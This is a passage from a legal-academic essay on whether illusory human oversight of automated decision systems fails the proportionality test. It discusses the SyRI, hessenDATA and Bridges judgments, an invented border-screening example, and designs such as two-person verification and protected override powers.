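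Some legal scholars add that the Court did not sufficiently assess the risks of discrimination. In paragraph 203, the Court relies on human reviewers to remove discriminatory results. It treats them mainly as a safeguard, although their own biases can also lead to discrimination. One such bias is selective adherence, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found in members of the public but not in civil servants.

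The objection about accuracy stands because the Court cited no figure for how often the officers were right. The Court's defenders can still make two fair points about authority and effort. Officers who reject at least five out of six hits are evidently not approving them automatically, and the Court did not simply trust reviewers to do well, since its judgment requires criteria, resources and records.

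### The Dutch SyRI judgment

SyRI, short for *Systeem Risico Indicatie*, linked records from different Dutch public bodies to detect fraud involving benefits, allowances and taxes. It produced risk reports on people who seemed worth investigating. Officials had to investigate before stopping anyone's payments, so on paper SyRI left more to human judgment than the system in the benefits office.

Seven parties, including the Dutch Jurists' Committee for Human Rights, challenged the SyRI legislation. On 5 February 2020, The Hague District Court ruled that it did not comply with Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights (*SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, 2020). According to ESCR-Net's *Nederlands Juristen Comité voor de Mensenrechten et al. v. The Netherlands*, the court weighed the government's interests against the invasion of privacy and found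 them too weak to justify it.

The main problem was that the government had not disclosed the risk model or its indicators, so outsiders could not test whether the model was accurate or fair. Liberties' *Dutch Court Rules Welfare Surveillance System Violates ECHR* reports that the system was not "transparent and controllable". Here, "controllable" means that outsiders can verify how the system works, not that an official can stop it. Liberties also mentions a substantial risk of discrimination and stigma for residents of the so-called problem neighbourhoods where the authorities used SyRI.

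Human review had little bearing on the outcome. The officials' later investigations were not enough for the legislation to be upheld, because the court considered that a risk report already significantly affected a person's private life. The legislation did not fail because of any lack of authority among those officials. A careful investigator might have cleared a claimant whom SyRI had wrongly flagged, but the claimant still could not have found out why the system had selected her.

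SyRI is therefore weak support for the claim that illusory oversight is disproportionate, even though it is a welfare case that closely resembles the benefits example. It better supports the claim that a court cannot balance harms and benefits if the state keeps the risk model secret. Both claims apply when a government relies on a reviewer who also has no access to the model, but the CJEU's concern about opaque systems in paragraph 195 of the passenger data judgment addresses that situation more directly than SyRI does.

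### The German judgment on police data analysis

In 2017 the German state of Hesse bought Gotham, a data analysis platform from the American company Palantir, and ran it as "hessenDATA". The platform combined police databases that officers had previously searched one by one with sources such as telephone traffic data and data from seized phones. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Automated data analysis* (2023), 2,099 people had access to it, and the police used it in about 14,000 cases a year. Hamburg had passed a law very similar to Hesse's in 2019 but had not yet used it.

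Officers started each hessenDATA analysis themselves in a particular case, rather than waiting for the system to send alerts. Only officers with special training, most of them criminal investigators, could use the data. This arrangement was promising by the usual measure of human involvement, because a qualified person decided when to use the tool and what to do with the results.

The Court nevertheless found that the analysis interfered with informational self-determination, a right to control the use of one's personal data that German courts derive from the Basic Law. The interference affects everyone whose data the police process in this way, who may include witnesses and victims as well as suspects. The analysis also counts as a separate interference from collecting the data, because combining old records can produce new knowledge about a person. The state therefore needs an additional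 justification that satisfies proportionality in the strict sense.

The more severe the interference, the stronger the justification must be. The Court measured severity mainly by the type and amount of data the police may use and the methods of analysis the law permits. If the interference is serious, the police may analyze data only to protect particularly weighty interests, such as people's lives, from a danger that is at least sufficiently identifiable. Legislators can relax this threshold only if they limit the data and methods so narrowly that the interference becomes much less severe.

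The laws in Hesse and Hamburg met neither condition. They let the police analyse data as a precaution to prevent serious crimes, without setting a high enough threshold. About 12,000 of Hesse's 14,000 annual cases relied on this power. The Court declared Hamburg's provision void but allowed Hesse to keep using its own under strict conditions until 30 September 2023 at the latest. A separate power to analyse data to avert a danger remained in force in both states because the complaints against it were inadmissible.

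Human review was marginal here too. The laws failed because they authorised too many analyses. Even an officer who interpreted every result perfectly would still have conducted searches that the Constitution did not allow. Human judgment had a small role in the temporary arrangement for Hesse, where the police had to confirm in writing in each case that the conditions were met and that the data were suitable for preventing the expected crime. The police therefore had to justify a search before using the software, whereas the benefits official reviews a result afterwards.

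The Court also held that the authorities must document and publish their rules for automated analysis, partly so that data protection officers can supervise the police. This is oversight in a different sense, because the officers check whether the police use the system lawfully and do not decide whether the software has identified the right person.

The Court did not decide how much human review could contribute to a proportionate system. It did not examine whether the procedural safeguards were sufficient for self-learning AI, because the complainants had not argued this point in enough detail. The judgment is therefore not authority for or against human review of AI outputs.

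### The Bridges judgment on facial recognition

South Wales Police tested live facial recognition on about 50 occasions between May 2017 and April 2019. Cameras filmed people in public places, and software called AFR Locate compared their faces with a watchlist, typically of 400 to 800 people. The police may have scanned around 500,000 faces in 2017 and 2018. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, said the cameras had captured him twice, once in a shopping street and once outside a defence exhibition.

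In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal described how police reviewed matches reported by facial recognition software. An officer compared the two pictures, and if he thought they showed different people, nothing further happened. If he agreed with the software, officers nearby could approach the person and, where the law allowed it, search or arrest them. The court noted that at least two people had to decide to act on a match.

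Operators had many false alerts to screen out. A police officer who reviewed deployments from mid-2017 to June 2018 counted 290 alerts, of which 208 (72%) were false. In the shopping street, two of the ten possible matches were false. The judgment records that there was no intervention in one of those two cases, which implies that officers did approach someone in the other. One case cannot establish an error rate, but it shows that a false match can get past the operator.

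Bridges won his appeal mainly because the interference with his private life was not "in accordance with the law", which Article 8 of the Convention requires in addition to proportionality. The police's policies gave individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras. One category covered people "where intelligence is required", which in the Court's view could include anyone of interest to the police. The operator's check could not fix this, because officers made these decisions before any match occurred.

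The judges did not need to consider proportionality after their finding on legality, but they did so because they had heard full argument on it. Their test closely matches the usual four steps. Bridges disputed only the balancing. The lower court had found that the police used the technology openly, for a limited time and in a limited area, to look for particular people. It had also found that any interference with Bridges's rights was very limited.

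Bridges's lawyer objected that the lower court should have counted the effect on everyone the cameras scanned. The Court of Appeal disagreed, partly because Bridges had complained about the effect on himself. It added that the effect on other people in his position was equally negligible, and that balancing was "not a question of simple multiplication". It therefore found the use of the technology proportionate on the two occasions.

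Neither court relied on the operator's check in this balancing. The lower court treated the absence of human involvement as a point in the police's favour. The software processed Bridges's face almost instantly and discarded the data, so no police officer had access to his personal information. The software does not match the great majority of people, and their privacy is better protected if no human looks at their data. The operator's check matters to the few people the software flags, and Bridges was not one of them.

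Human review was thus marginal to the proportionality finding. The finding was also narrow, since it concerned one man and two deployments, and the Court of Appeal asked only whether the lower court had been wrong, without assessing proportionality afresh. If the police had stopped Bridges because of a false match, the interference would have been greater, and the judges might have had to consider whether the operator's check was good enough.

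The Court of Appeal did discuss the human check, but under British public authorities' duty to consider how their policies might contribute to discrimination. Bridges argued that facial recognition software can misidentify women and people from ethnic minorities more often, and that the police had not properly investigated this risk. The lower court had rejected the argument, in part because it considered the officer's review of each match "an important failsafe".

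The Court of Appeal held that this "human failsafe" did not satisfy the duty, for three reasons. The duty concerns the process an authority follows when it adopts a policy, so a later check of individual matches is not relevant to it. People also make mistakes, particularly when identifying strangers, which is why English judges warn juries about identification evidence. Finally, the check did not address Bridges's complaint that the police had never obtained information about possible bias in their software.

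The police also relied on their figures for the 290 alerts, which they thought showed no bias. The Court found these figures insufficient because the police knew the sex and ethnicity of the people the software had flagged, but not of everyone it had scanned. The system deleted the other faces almost immediately. If 98% of alerts concern white people, this may mean that the software treats everyone alike, or only that nearly everyone in the street was white.

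In the passenger data judgment two years later, the CJEU relied on individual reviewers to exclude discriminatory results. The two rulings are compatible because they apply different rules, and the CJEU also required units to choose non-discriminatory criteria. But the Court of Appeal better recognised the limits of reviewing individual cases. An officer comparing two photographs can reject a false match but cannot tell from them whether the software produces more false matches for Black women than for white men.

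## Why does illusory oversight fail the proportionality test?

None of these four courts struck down a system because its human reviewers were powerless. Kaczmarczyk reads the SyRI judgment as indirect support for doing so, but the Hague court objected mainly to the secrecy of the risk model. The argument against illusory oversight therefore has to be pieced together. Part of it comes from the CJEU, which made the suitability of passenger screening depend on effective human verification, and most of the rest comes from scholars.

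A government that cites human review to justify an AI system loses this defence if the review is illusory. It then has to justify the system as if nobody reviewed its output. Many systems would then fail the proportionality test because people would have to bear too many uncorrected errors. Others would still pass, so the title of the argument is slightly too strong. Whether a system fails depends on how much the government needed human review to justify it.

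### Two things a court can test

When the benefits claimant goes to court, she challenges the profiling and the loss of her payments. The government can cite the official's review in its defence, but the court still tests the measure for proportionality. Lazcoz and de Hert (2022), in *Humans in the GDPR and AIA Governance of Automated and Algorithmic Systems*, point out that whether processing interferes with privacy depends on how it affects a person, whether or not a human intervened. They cite the SyRI judgment, in which the court declined to decide whether the risk reports were automated decisions under the GDPR because the answer was irrelevant to Article 8 of the Convention.

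A court could also test the duty to provide oversight for proportionality. A company that has to hire 50 reviewers might argue that the duty limits its freedom to conduct a business, which the EU Charter protects. EU legislators foresaw a related complaint from public authorities. Article 14(5) of the AI Act normally requires two people to confirm a biometric match, but it makes an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law considers this requirement disproportionate. "Disproportionate" probably refers to the burden on the authorities. A police force has no fundamental right to save staff time, so the term has a looser meaning here than in the constitutional test.

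A duty to provide human oversight is unsuitable for its aim if a company can comply by paying someone to click "confirm", because the duty then costs money and protects nobody. But a company that successfully challenged the duty on this ground could dismiss the reviewer and keep the software, which would not help anyone the software had wrongly flagged. Someone in that position has to challenge the measure itself rather than the oversight duty.

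### An invented example: screening a million travellers

Suppose, using invented figures, that a border agency's software screens a million travellers, 100 of whom are targets involved in serious crime. It flags 80 of the targets and 0.5% of everyone else, about 5,000 people. A reviewer decides on each flag before the police question anyone. One reviewer might approve every flag. Another might examine them and clear 95% of the innocent travellers flagged, but also mistakenly clear 8 of the targets.

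| | Reviewer approves everything | Reviewer examines each flag |
|---|---|---|
| Targets passed to the police | 80 | 72 |
| Innocent travellers passed to the police | 5,000 | 250 |
| Total | 5,080 | 322 |
| Share who are targets | 1.6% | 22% |
| Innocent travellers for each target | 63 | 3.5 |

The software correctly clears 99.5% of innocent travellers, and an agency could truthfully advertise that figure. But because innocent travellers outnumber targets by almost 10,000 to one, the 0.5% who are wrongly flagged make up almost the entire list.

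The approving reviewer hands the police exactly the list that the software produced. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes a human and an AI system working together as a computation that pauses to put questions to the human. A question is "real" only if the answer could change the output. The benefits official gets no real question, because the payments stop whatever she thinks.

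Chiodo and colleagues' classification needs some care in a legal argument. They call it "trivial monitoring" when a person can only stop a process, like a driver who can take or ignore the one route an app suggests. The careful reviewer at the border can only withhold a flag, so she could count as a trivial monitor too, yet she spares 4,750 innocent people an interview. Chiodo and colleagues also mention that stopping a process may be a crucial safety role.

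### Suitability

The CJEU left open in its judgment whether screening without working verification is unsuitable. To establish that it is, a claimant would also have to show that the unreviewed flags are too unreliable to serve the aim.

In the invented example, this premise is false by the usual standard, which only requires a measure to contribute to its aim. The police would find one target in every 10,000 interviews if they questioned travellers at random, and one in about 64 if they used the unreviewed list. The software therefore helps them greatly, even though nearly everyone they question is innocent.

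The premise becomes more plausible if the police cannot question everyone on the list. Suppose they have time for 500 interviews. They would find about 8 targets by working through the unreviewed list in random order, but 72 by questioning all 322 people on the reviewed list. A court could reasonably say that the screening works properly only with the review, which fits the CJEU's wording. Still, finding 8 targets contributes something, and a measure can be suitable without being the best one available.

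Suitability is a weak ground for challenging the whole screening system, but a better one for challenging human review as a safeguard. A review that never changes a result cannot help protect travellers, so a court should not count it as a safeguard at the later steps of the test. Applying suitability to the safeguard is a reconstruction, since the CJEU applied that step to the screening system as a whole.

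### What should the reviewer achieve?

Whether a review contributes anything depends on its purpose, which governments often leave vague. Schwemer and Koivisto argue on Verfassungsblog that human involvement needs clearer conceptual foundations to give people genuine protection. According to an opinion piece by the research programme AlgoSoc, the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price distinguish eight possible roles for a human in the loop.

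A shorter list of reasons for human oversight is enough for the proportionality test. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (*Better together*, 2025) reviewed literature from several disciplines and found three reasons for thinking that human oversight makes AI decisions fairer. A human may correct the system's errors and biases. The law can hold a human responsible. A human can also bring empathy to a decision and consider circumstances that the system ignores.

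The travellers' figures measure only the correction of errors. Corrêa and colleagues illustrate this purpose with a similar case, in which police officers review air passengers flagged by AI, because the system produces only probabilities. A reviewer who approves everything corrects no errors, so her review fails completely by this standard.

The result may differ if the government's purpose is to have someone be responsible. Corrêa and colleagues explain that an AI system has no legal personality and cannot be liable, whereas liability can make people compensate victims and deter carelessness. If the border reviewer could have rejected a flag and did not bother to look, a court or her employer can hold her to account, and the review has achieved part of this purpose despite passing on 5,000 innocent people. If her instructions forbade her to reject flags, the threat of liability could not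 have changed what she did, because she had no choice.

The law also probably does not need a reviewer to find a responsible party. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, a 2026 book, treats oversight under Article 14 of the AI Act as a means of controlling the system. It places accountability under Article 5(2) of the GDPR with the organisation that decides how to use the data, and that accountability does not move to an employee when she approves a result. On that view, the border agency was responsible throughout.

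A hearing differs from a careful review of the file because it can bring out facts the file doesn't contain. Corrêa and colleagues imagine a teacher who talks to a failing student and learns that he has a learning disability or looks after his siblings. She could not have learned this from his marks, however carefully she checked them. Likewise, even the reviewer who clears 95% of the wrong flags gives nobody a hearing if she works only from files. A colleague who approves flags without reading them could still give a proper hearing later, if he listens to a traveller's explanation and has the power to let her go.

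Leiden University's *Human in the loop* (2026) summarises the work of the EU law scholar Melanie Fink, who divides human oversight into three roles, concerned with outputs, process and accountability. She thinks people are not very good at checking whether an algorithm's output is accurate, but can be the "ear" that affected people are entitled to. A government that agrees might justify keeping officials involved because they listen to affected people, and rely on something else to catch errors.

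Hearings can be illusory too. Popescu Ljungholm (2026) argues in *Ensuring Justice and Non-Discrimination in Automated Decision-Making* that the right to be heard becomes a mere formality when someone cannot find out the basis of a decision. A traveller who does not know that the software flagged her for paying in cash cannot explain that her bank card had expired.

These purposes can also conflict. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes how restricting what an overseer may do in order to prevent accidents can make a system safer, but weakens the connection between her actions and the result, and so also her moral responsibility for it. Chiodo and colleagues find a related trade-off when a human and an AI system take turns working on a problem. The human has more chances to spot mistakes, but it becomes harder to say who was responsible for the result. A court therefore has to know which purpose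 the government relies on before it can decide whether the review is illusory.

### Necessity

The claimant would naturally propose the same system with real human review as the less intrusive alternative. In the traveller example, this alternative would spare 4,750 innocent people an interview.

Careful review would not reduce every part of the interference, because the software would still process the data of a million travellers. The reviewer would also read the files of about 5,000 innocent people, which itself intrudes on their privacy. In *Bridges*, the lower court thought that people's privacy was better protected if no officer saw their data. Most travellers would presumably rather have a stranger read their booking details than be taken aside by the police, but the government can dispute this where the files contain more sensitive information.

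Whether real review works as well is a harder question. The government can point out that the careful reviewer misses 8 of the 80 targets. If each of those 8 might be planning an attack, a court may well refuse to accept that identifying 72 targets is as good as identifying all 80.

The answer depends on how many people the police can question. With 500 interviews, they find 72 targets from the reviewed list and about 8 from the unreviewed list. They would need about 4,570 interviews to find 72 targets from the unreviewed list, and more to exceed that number. A police force with very large resources could defeat the claimant's alternative, but one with ordinary resources would be defending a method that finds fewer targets and questions more innocent people.

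Real review takes time, as governments also object, but it may save more time than it uses. Suppose a careful review takes 10 minutes and a police interview takes an hour. Reviewing 5,080 flags and questioning 322 people would take about 1,170 hours, while questioning everyone on the unreviewed list would take 5,080 hours. In this example, review saves time as long as it takes less than about 56 minutes per flag.

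The benefits office, by contrast, can stop someone's payments with one click, whether the claimant is innocent or guilty. If each of the official's 300 daily files needed 20 minutes, the office would have to employ 13 or 14 people to do her job. The extra staff would save the office little, because claimants bear most of the cost of its mistakes. The objection is strong here, and the claimant may do better with a cheaper alternative, such as a letter asking her to explain the discrepancy before the payments stop.

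Critics of human oversight also weaken the case for replacing illusory review with real review. The figures assume a reviewer who catches 95% of wrong flags, but the experiments on automation bias do not show that real reviewers would do so. Suppose a reviewer with full authority and plenty of time cleared only half of the innocent travellers and a quarter of the targets. She would leave 2,560 people flagged, of whom 2.3% would be targets. That percentage is hardly better than if she had approved every flag, and she would have wrongly cleared 20 targets. If Green is right that people are generally poor at this task, making the review real may achieve little. The claimant would then have to argue for a different system, or for none.

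### Balancing

At this step, the claimant argues that without a working review, the harm outweighs the gain. As the table shows, the police question roughly 63 innocent travellers for each target if the reviewer approves every flag, and three or four if she examines the flags.

Whether 63 is too many depends on what the police do to them. A court might accept two minutes of questions at the passport desk if that helps find a serious criminal, but it would be much less likely to accept a night in a cell. The government goes wrong when it asks the court to weigh the harm to 250 innocent people, because its reviewers in fact let 5,000 through. Illusory oversight probably matters most at this step of the three, because the court only has to count the harm correctly and does not have to find a perfect alternative.

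The pretence of oversight also causes harm that would not occur if the agency openly had no reviewer, and some of that harm falls on the overseer. Madeleine Clare Elish, a researcher on technology and society, used the term "moral crumple zone" in 2019 for a person who takes the blame when a complex system fails. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the system and whoever built it. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies the idea to a nurse who has become the human in the loop for a medical chatbot. When the chatbot recommends a medicine that the patient must not take, people blame the nurse for not catching the error.

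Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, uses a similar term, "liability sponge". His main example is a self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 after its software failed to classify her correctly. Uber reached a civil settlement with her family, while prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. The driver had been streaming a television show and could presumably have braked, so unlike the benefits official, she was not powerless. Htin argues that people stop paying attention when they have to watch a system that nearly always works, and that Uber's design depended on the driver staying attentive anyway.

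Fink's other example is social workers who use predictive software. They get the blame for ignoring the data if they override it and a tragedy follows, but they also get the blame if they follow it and it discriminates. According to Leiden University, Fink says civil servants are set up for failure when they are formally accountable for a decision but lack the understanding or time to influence it.

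It is less clear how a court should count this harm, because the claimant's case concerns her own rights and the unfairness is to the official. A court could consider it directly if the official brought her own case, for example after a dismissal. In the claimant's case it matters indirectly, because an office that can blame an official for each wrong decision has less reason to fix the software, so more claimants may lose their payments. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* therefore treats mass approvals by an overworked reviewer as evidence that the oversight was badly designed, and looks for the remedy at the earlier stage where the error entered. It notes that no court has yet divided responsibility between the organisation that runs an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) and the person who reviews it.

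The claimant can rely more easily on harm that affects her. Fink warns that putting a human in the loop should not become an excuse to relax other safeguards. Suppose the border agency adjusts its software to find a few more targets, knowing that it will flag 1% of innocent travellers instead of 0.5%. Its managers accept this because they expect the reviewers to clear most of those travellers. If the reviewers instead approve every flag, another 5,000 innocent people face questioning. Illusory review can therefore leave travellers worse off than no review, because without reviewers the managers might have kept the 0.5% setting.

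Legal safeguards can weaken in the same way. Popescu Ljungholm, drawing on Claudio Sarra, argues that the AI Act's oversight duty can work as an exemption, because even a perfunctory reviewer removes a decision from the scope of Article 22 of the GDPR. This overstates the law, since the 2017 guidelines and the Amsterdam Court of Appeal refused to count symbolic review as human involvement. However, decisions can still escape Article 22 in practice when claimants do not know they have anything to challenge. Kaczmarczyk similarly warns that symbolic review can legitimise a system while hiding that nobody controls it.

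These are arguments about incentives. To use them in the balancing, the claimant would need some evidence that her own office relaxed a safeguard or kept a bad system because it had a reviewer.

### Could a system pass without a reviewer?

Suppose the border agency buys better software, which flags 90 of the 100 targets and only 10 innocent travellers. The police question each flagged person briefly and tell them why. Anyone who objects can appeal to an official with the power to correct the record, and independent auditors test the software every month. A court might well find this proportionate. If the agency also employs someone who approves all 100 flags without reading them, her work is pointless, but it does not make the measure disproportionate.

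The argument fails in such a case because the government does not need the review. It would also fail for a less accurate system if being flagged had little effect on people. A court should not strike down a scheme just because its human review is ineffective, since the court's task is to decide whether the limit on people's rights is justified.

For some systems, checking every output may be impossible. Htin gives the example of software that detects tumours from image patterns invisible to the human eye. If a hospital bought this software because it detects more than doctors can, a rule requiring a doctor to verify each result by looking at the same image would itself create illusory oversight. The hospital would learn more about the software's accuracy by comparing its results with later biopsies.

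Some scholars would therefore move oversight from individuals to institutions. *From human-in-the-loop to institutional oversight* (2026) argues that responsibility for AI in the courts should not rest solely with judges, who may lack full control over the systems they use, and proposes dedicated oversight bodies. Lazcoz and de Hert take a middle position. They would keep human intervention as part of how an organisation shows that it complies with the GDPR, but insist that it "will not work without human governance", including impact assessments that continue while the system is in use.

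But appeals and audits also have gaps. The official who hears an appeal is another human reviewer, whose review can be as illusory as the first. Appeals protect only the people who bring them, and they come too late for a claimant who cannot pay this month's rent. Audits are good at finding that a system treats one group badly, but they do not find the individual whose record someone mixed up with her neighbour's. A government that wants to do without a reviewer has to show that these other safeguards cover the harm in question.

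A state may also have no choice but to use human reviewers. In the passenger data case, the directive and the CJEU both required individual review of every hit, so a member state could not replace the reviewers with better software and an appeals office.

### How much discretion do legislators have?

Courts usually leave legislators some room to choose between reasonable measures, especially where the facts are uncertain. A parliament that relies on trained officials to catch errors can cite research in which people did so. The evidence is mixed, and a judge has no special ability to predict how well officials will perform in an office that has not been set up yet.

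This discretion shrinks as the interference becomes more serious. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), which annulled an EU directive on storing phone and internet records, the CJEU held that the importance of data protection and the seriousness of the interference reduced the legislature's discretion. In *S. and Marper* (2008), on police storage of DNA and fingerprints, the European Court of Human Rights said that a state claiming a pioneering role in new technology bears a special responsibility for striking the right balance.

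The strength of the argument also depends on why the oversight is illusory. The argument is strongest when reviewers lack the authority to reject the system's output. The office can look up whether the benefits official's instructions allow her to reject a score, and no sensible theory of discretion requires a judge to assume that she can do what her employer forbids. The argument is weaker when reviewers have authority but little time, and weakest when they have both but still trust the system too much. In that last case, a court may defer for a while to parliament's prediction about whether officials with enough time will resist automation bias.

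### Private companies

A bank or employer does not normally have to pass the proportionality test, so a customer whom a bank rejects cannot use the argument directly against the bank. She could instead challenge the law that lets the bank rely on a token reviewer, arguing that the state failed to protect her. Her case would be harder to win than the benefits claimant's because the state may protect customers in many ways, including appeals, audits, bans or damages, and she would have to convince a court that the protections it chose are inadequate as a whole.

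She will usually do better under ordinary legislation, where the legal questions are narrower. According to Lazcoz and de Hert, the Italian data protection authority fined the food delivery company Foodinho €2.6 million in 2021 for using discriminatory algorithms to manage its riders. Among other violations, the authority found that the company had not taken the measures that Article 22(3) of the GDPR requires, including a right to human intervention. Kaczmarczyk cites a 2020 case in which a court in Bologna applied discrimination law to the algorithm that the delivery company Deliveroo used for its riders.

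Htin applies a formula from negligence law, associated with the American judge Learned Hand, under which a party is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its gravity. Suppose examining a file properly costs a bank €10, and each unexamined file carries a 2% risk of an error that costs the customer €1,000. The expected loss is €20 per file. If the examination would prevent nearly all such errors, the bank is negligent to skip it, and having a reviewer who only clicks "confirm" is no defence. If the reviewer would catch fewer than half of the errors even after reading the file, the examination costs more than it saves, and skipping it would not be negligent under this formula.

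## Which oversight designs could meet the standard?

None of the courts discussed so far has approved a general model of human review. The CJEU came closest with its rules for reviewing passenger data. Legislators, regulators and scholars have suggested other designs, most of which address one or two of the defects that make oversight illusory.

### Assumptions that undermine a design

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) checks how EU institutions handle personal data. Its 2025 report gives practical advice and expressly avoids legal interpretation. It examines twelve common assumptions about human oversight and finds them flawed. Six of them matter most to anyone designing a review:

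| Assumption | Why it can fail | What the EDPS recommends |
|---|---|---|
| The system will hand unusual cases to a human | It may have no mechanism for detecting them or passing them on | Build in limits that halt the system outside its intended conditions |
| A decision is not automated if a human supervises it | Staff may simply adopt the system's suggestion | Where staff rely heavily on a system, treat it as if it ran by itself |
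| Reviewers have the authority to disagree | They may fear the consequences if the system later proves right | Let staff override without fear of penalties |
| Explanations improve oversight | A neat explanation can make a wrong result more convincing | Consider models that people can interpret directly when the stakes are high |
| Reviewers know what to do | Organisations often give them no clear instructions | Train them on examples of the system's failures and how to respond |
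| Human oversight can make up for a faulty system | Many faults are subtle, and reliance on reviewers can delay repairs | Test the system before use, and reject it if its flaws are fundamental |

The EDPS cites a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients described in short texts. The clinicians chose the right treatment less often when they received a wrong recommendation with a brief, easily understood explanation.

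The report also recommends stable jobs and enough time for reviewers, regular external audits, and a way for affected people to report errors. After a mistake, the organisation should investigate its own procedures, alert settings and workloads rather than simply blame the reviewer.

Six designs turn this kind of advice into procedures. Courts have not sorted them by the steps of the proportionality test, so the classification in the third column below is a reconstruction.

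| Design | Main defect it addresses | Where it helps in the test | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people verify each match | Individual error and inattention | Balancing | Article 14(5) of the AI Act, from December 2027 |
| Written criteria and recorded reasons | Lack of understanding | Balancing, and proof at every step | The CJEU requires both for passenger data |
| Judgement before the output appears | Dependence on the system's view | Necessity and balancing | Proposal |
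| Protected power to override and suspend | Lack of authority | Suitability of the review as a safeguard | Regulators and the CJEU require the power, but its protection is mostly a proposal |
| Institutionalised distrust | Poor motivation | Necessity and balancing | Proposal |
| Justification and public approval before use | All of them, if the evidence is honest | Suitability and necessity | Proposal, with local models in the United States |

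None of these designs gives reviewers more time. An office has to provide that separately, by hiring more people or sending them fewer cases.

### Two people verify each match

Article 14(5) of the AI Act covers remote biometric identification, such as cameras that search a crowd for faces on a list. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not cover a passport gate that only compares a traveller with her own photograph.

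The benefit of requiring two people to confirm each match depends on whether they make different mistakes. Suppose a stadium's cameras produce 100 false matches in a season, and each checker wrongly confirms 20 of them. If their errors are independent, both will confirm only about 4. But if the same 20 lookalikes fool both checkers, the second checker catches none of the first one's mistakes. The stadium also loses some correct matches. If each checker confirms 95% of them and their errors are independent, both will confirm only about 90%.

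The EDPS describes two ways to organise this two-person check. One person can review the other's decision, which suits cases where there is time to reflect. Or both can decide without knowing the other's view, which prevents the first opinion from influencing the second. The word "separately" in Article 14(5) fits independent decisions better, though it does not clearly forbid the second checker from seeing the first result.

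A second person is no guarantee of real review, as the Amsterdam ruling on Uber's two-person checks shows.

The exemption for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum applies only where EU or national law treats the two checks as disproportionate, so a police force cannot exempt itself. But a false match in these areas can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

The exemption removes a duty under the AI Act but leaves the constitutional test in place. Someone arrested after a false match could argue at the necessity stage that a second check would have been less intrusive and just as effective. The government would have a good answer if the suspect could have left the station before a second officer looked at the pictures, but a much weaker one if it only wanted to avoid paying another officer.

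### Written criteria and recorded reasons

A reviewer who has to apply written criteria and explain her conclusion leaves evidence of how she reached it. The CJEU required criteria and documentation for passenger screening. Galetta and Hofmann (2023) argue in *Evolving AI-based automation* that authorities' much older duty to give reasons for their decisions leads to a similar result in public administration generally. This duty is part of the EU principle of good administration, which also binds member states when they apply EU law.

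In their view, an authority that used AI should give fuller reasons than usual. It should state:

- that it used an automated system;
- which databases and information the system took into account in this case;
- how the system processed that information;
- how the output influenced the decision.

Galetta and Hofmann derive this from the duty of care, which requires authorities to base their decisions on complete, accurate and reliable information. A general description of the software is not enough because it does not explain the individual decision. They cite a 2016 French law that lets people ask for an algorithm's criteria and their weights, and find the early experience with it unpromising for the same reason.

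An official might give the benefits claimant adequate reasons by stating that the software found an undeclared account ending 4471, that she said it belonged to her mother, and that the official rejected this explanation because her own wages go into the account. She could then dispute each point. Galetta and Hofmann warn against software that constructs a plausible reason for an output afterwards, since that reason may differ from what determined the result.

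The duty should apply to confirmations as well as overrides, so that agreeing is not the easier choice. According to Galetta and Hofmann, an official who doubts an output may also have to search all the databases by hand, and will do so only in exceptional cases. Apparent automation bias may therefore be an effect of the procedure. The office can reduce the pressure to agree by attaching the underlying records to each flag.

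Good reasons take time to write, and an official with 90 seconds per file will probably paste in the same sentence every time. The duty to give reasons is settled law, but Galetta and Hofmann's detailed account of what it requires is their own argument. They also read the CJEU's exclusion of self-learning systems as covering only technology that leaves people without the information they need for a review. This reading fits the Court's concern about opaque systems but is more permissive than the judgment's wording.

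### Judgement before the output appears

An office can ask the reviewer to record her own view before she sees the system's. The EDPS suggests this for non-urgent tasks, and Green lists it among techniques that have improved decisions in some experiments. It barely helped the radiologists who saw secretly altered ratings of breast images, so an office should test it before relying on it.

The benefits office would have a further difficulty because its official receives only files that the software has flagged, so she knows the software's result before she opens one. The office could mix in unflagged files, but officials would then read the bank records of people whom nobody suspects, which is a new interference with privacy. A more modest version would show her the discrepancy and the records but hide the claimant's suspicion score.

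The design takes about as much time as deciding without AI, and it is useless where people cannot do the task unaided. A claimant could propose it as a less restrictive alternative under the necessity test, but she would need evidence that it prevents errors in work like the official's.

### A protected power to override and suspend

Reviewers may have the power to reject a result and still be afraid to use it. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much support they received. Advisers could change the category, but according to the EDPS they had too many cases, too little training and no clear guidance, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above.

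An employer protects the power to override by putting it in writing, not punishing overrides made in good faith, and setting no targets that staff can meet only by agreeing with the system. Australia's Robodebt scheme shows why targets matter. Between 2016 and 2019, it compared welfare recipients' declared income with tax data and issued debt notices when the two did not match. The EDPS reports that staff could in theory override the results, but that management rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy, and many employees processed them without proper review.

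Removing penalties may not be enough. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Some received recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias, and others from one that was not. The EDPS reports that participants were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and that they tended to put the company's interests before fairness. An employer that wants reviewers to protect applicants has to make that part of their job.

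Reviewers also need a way to suspend the system. If an official rejects the same kind of false flag 20 times in a week, correcting each new one does not fix the underlying problem. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, read the AI Act as requiring deployers to suspend a high-risk system when risks to health, safety or fundamental rights arise. But they find no clear duty on deployers to carry out the oversight measures the provider specifies.

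Reviewers who can override a system will sometimes reject correct results, and the system cannot detect fraud while it is suspended. The 2017 data protection guidelines and the passenger data judgment nevertheless support the power to override, but neither covers bonuses or dismissals.

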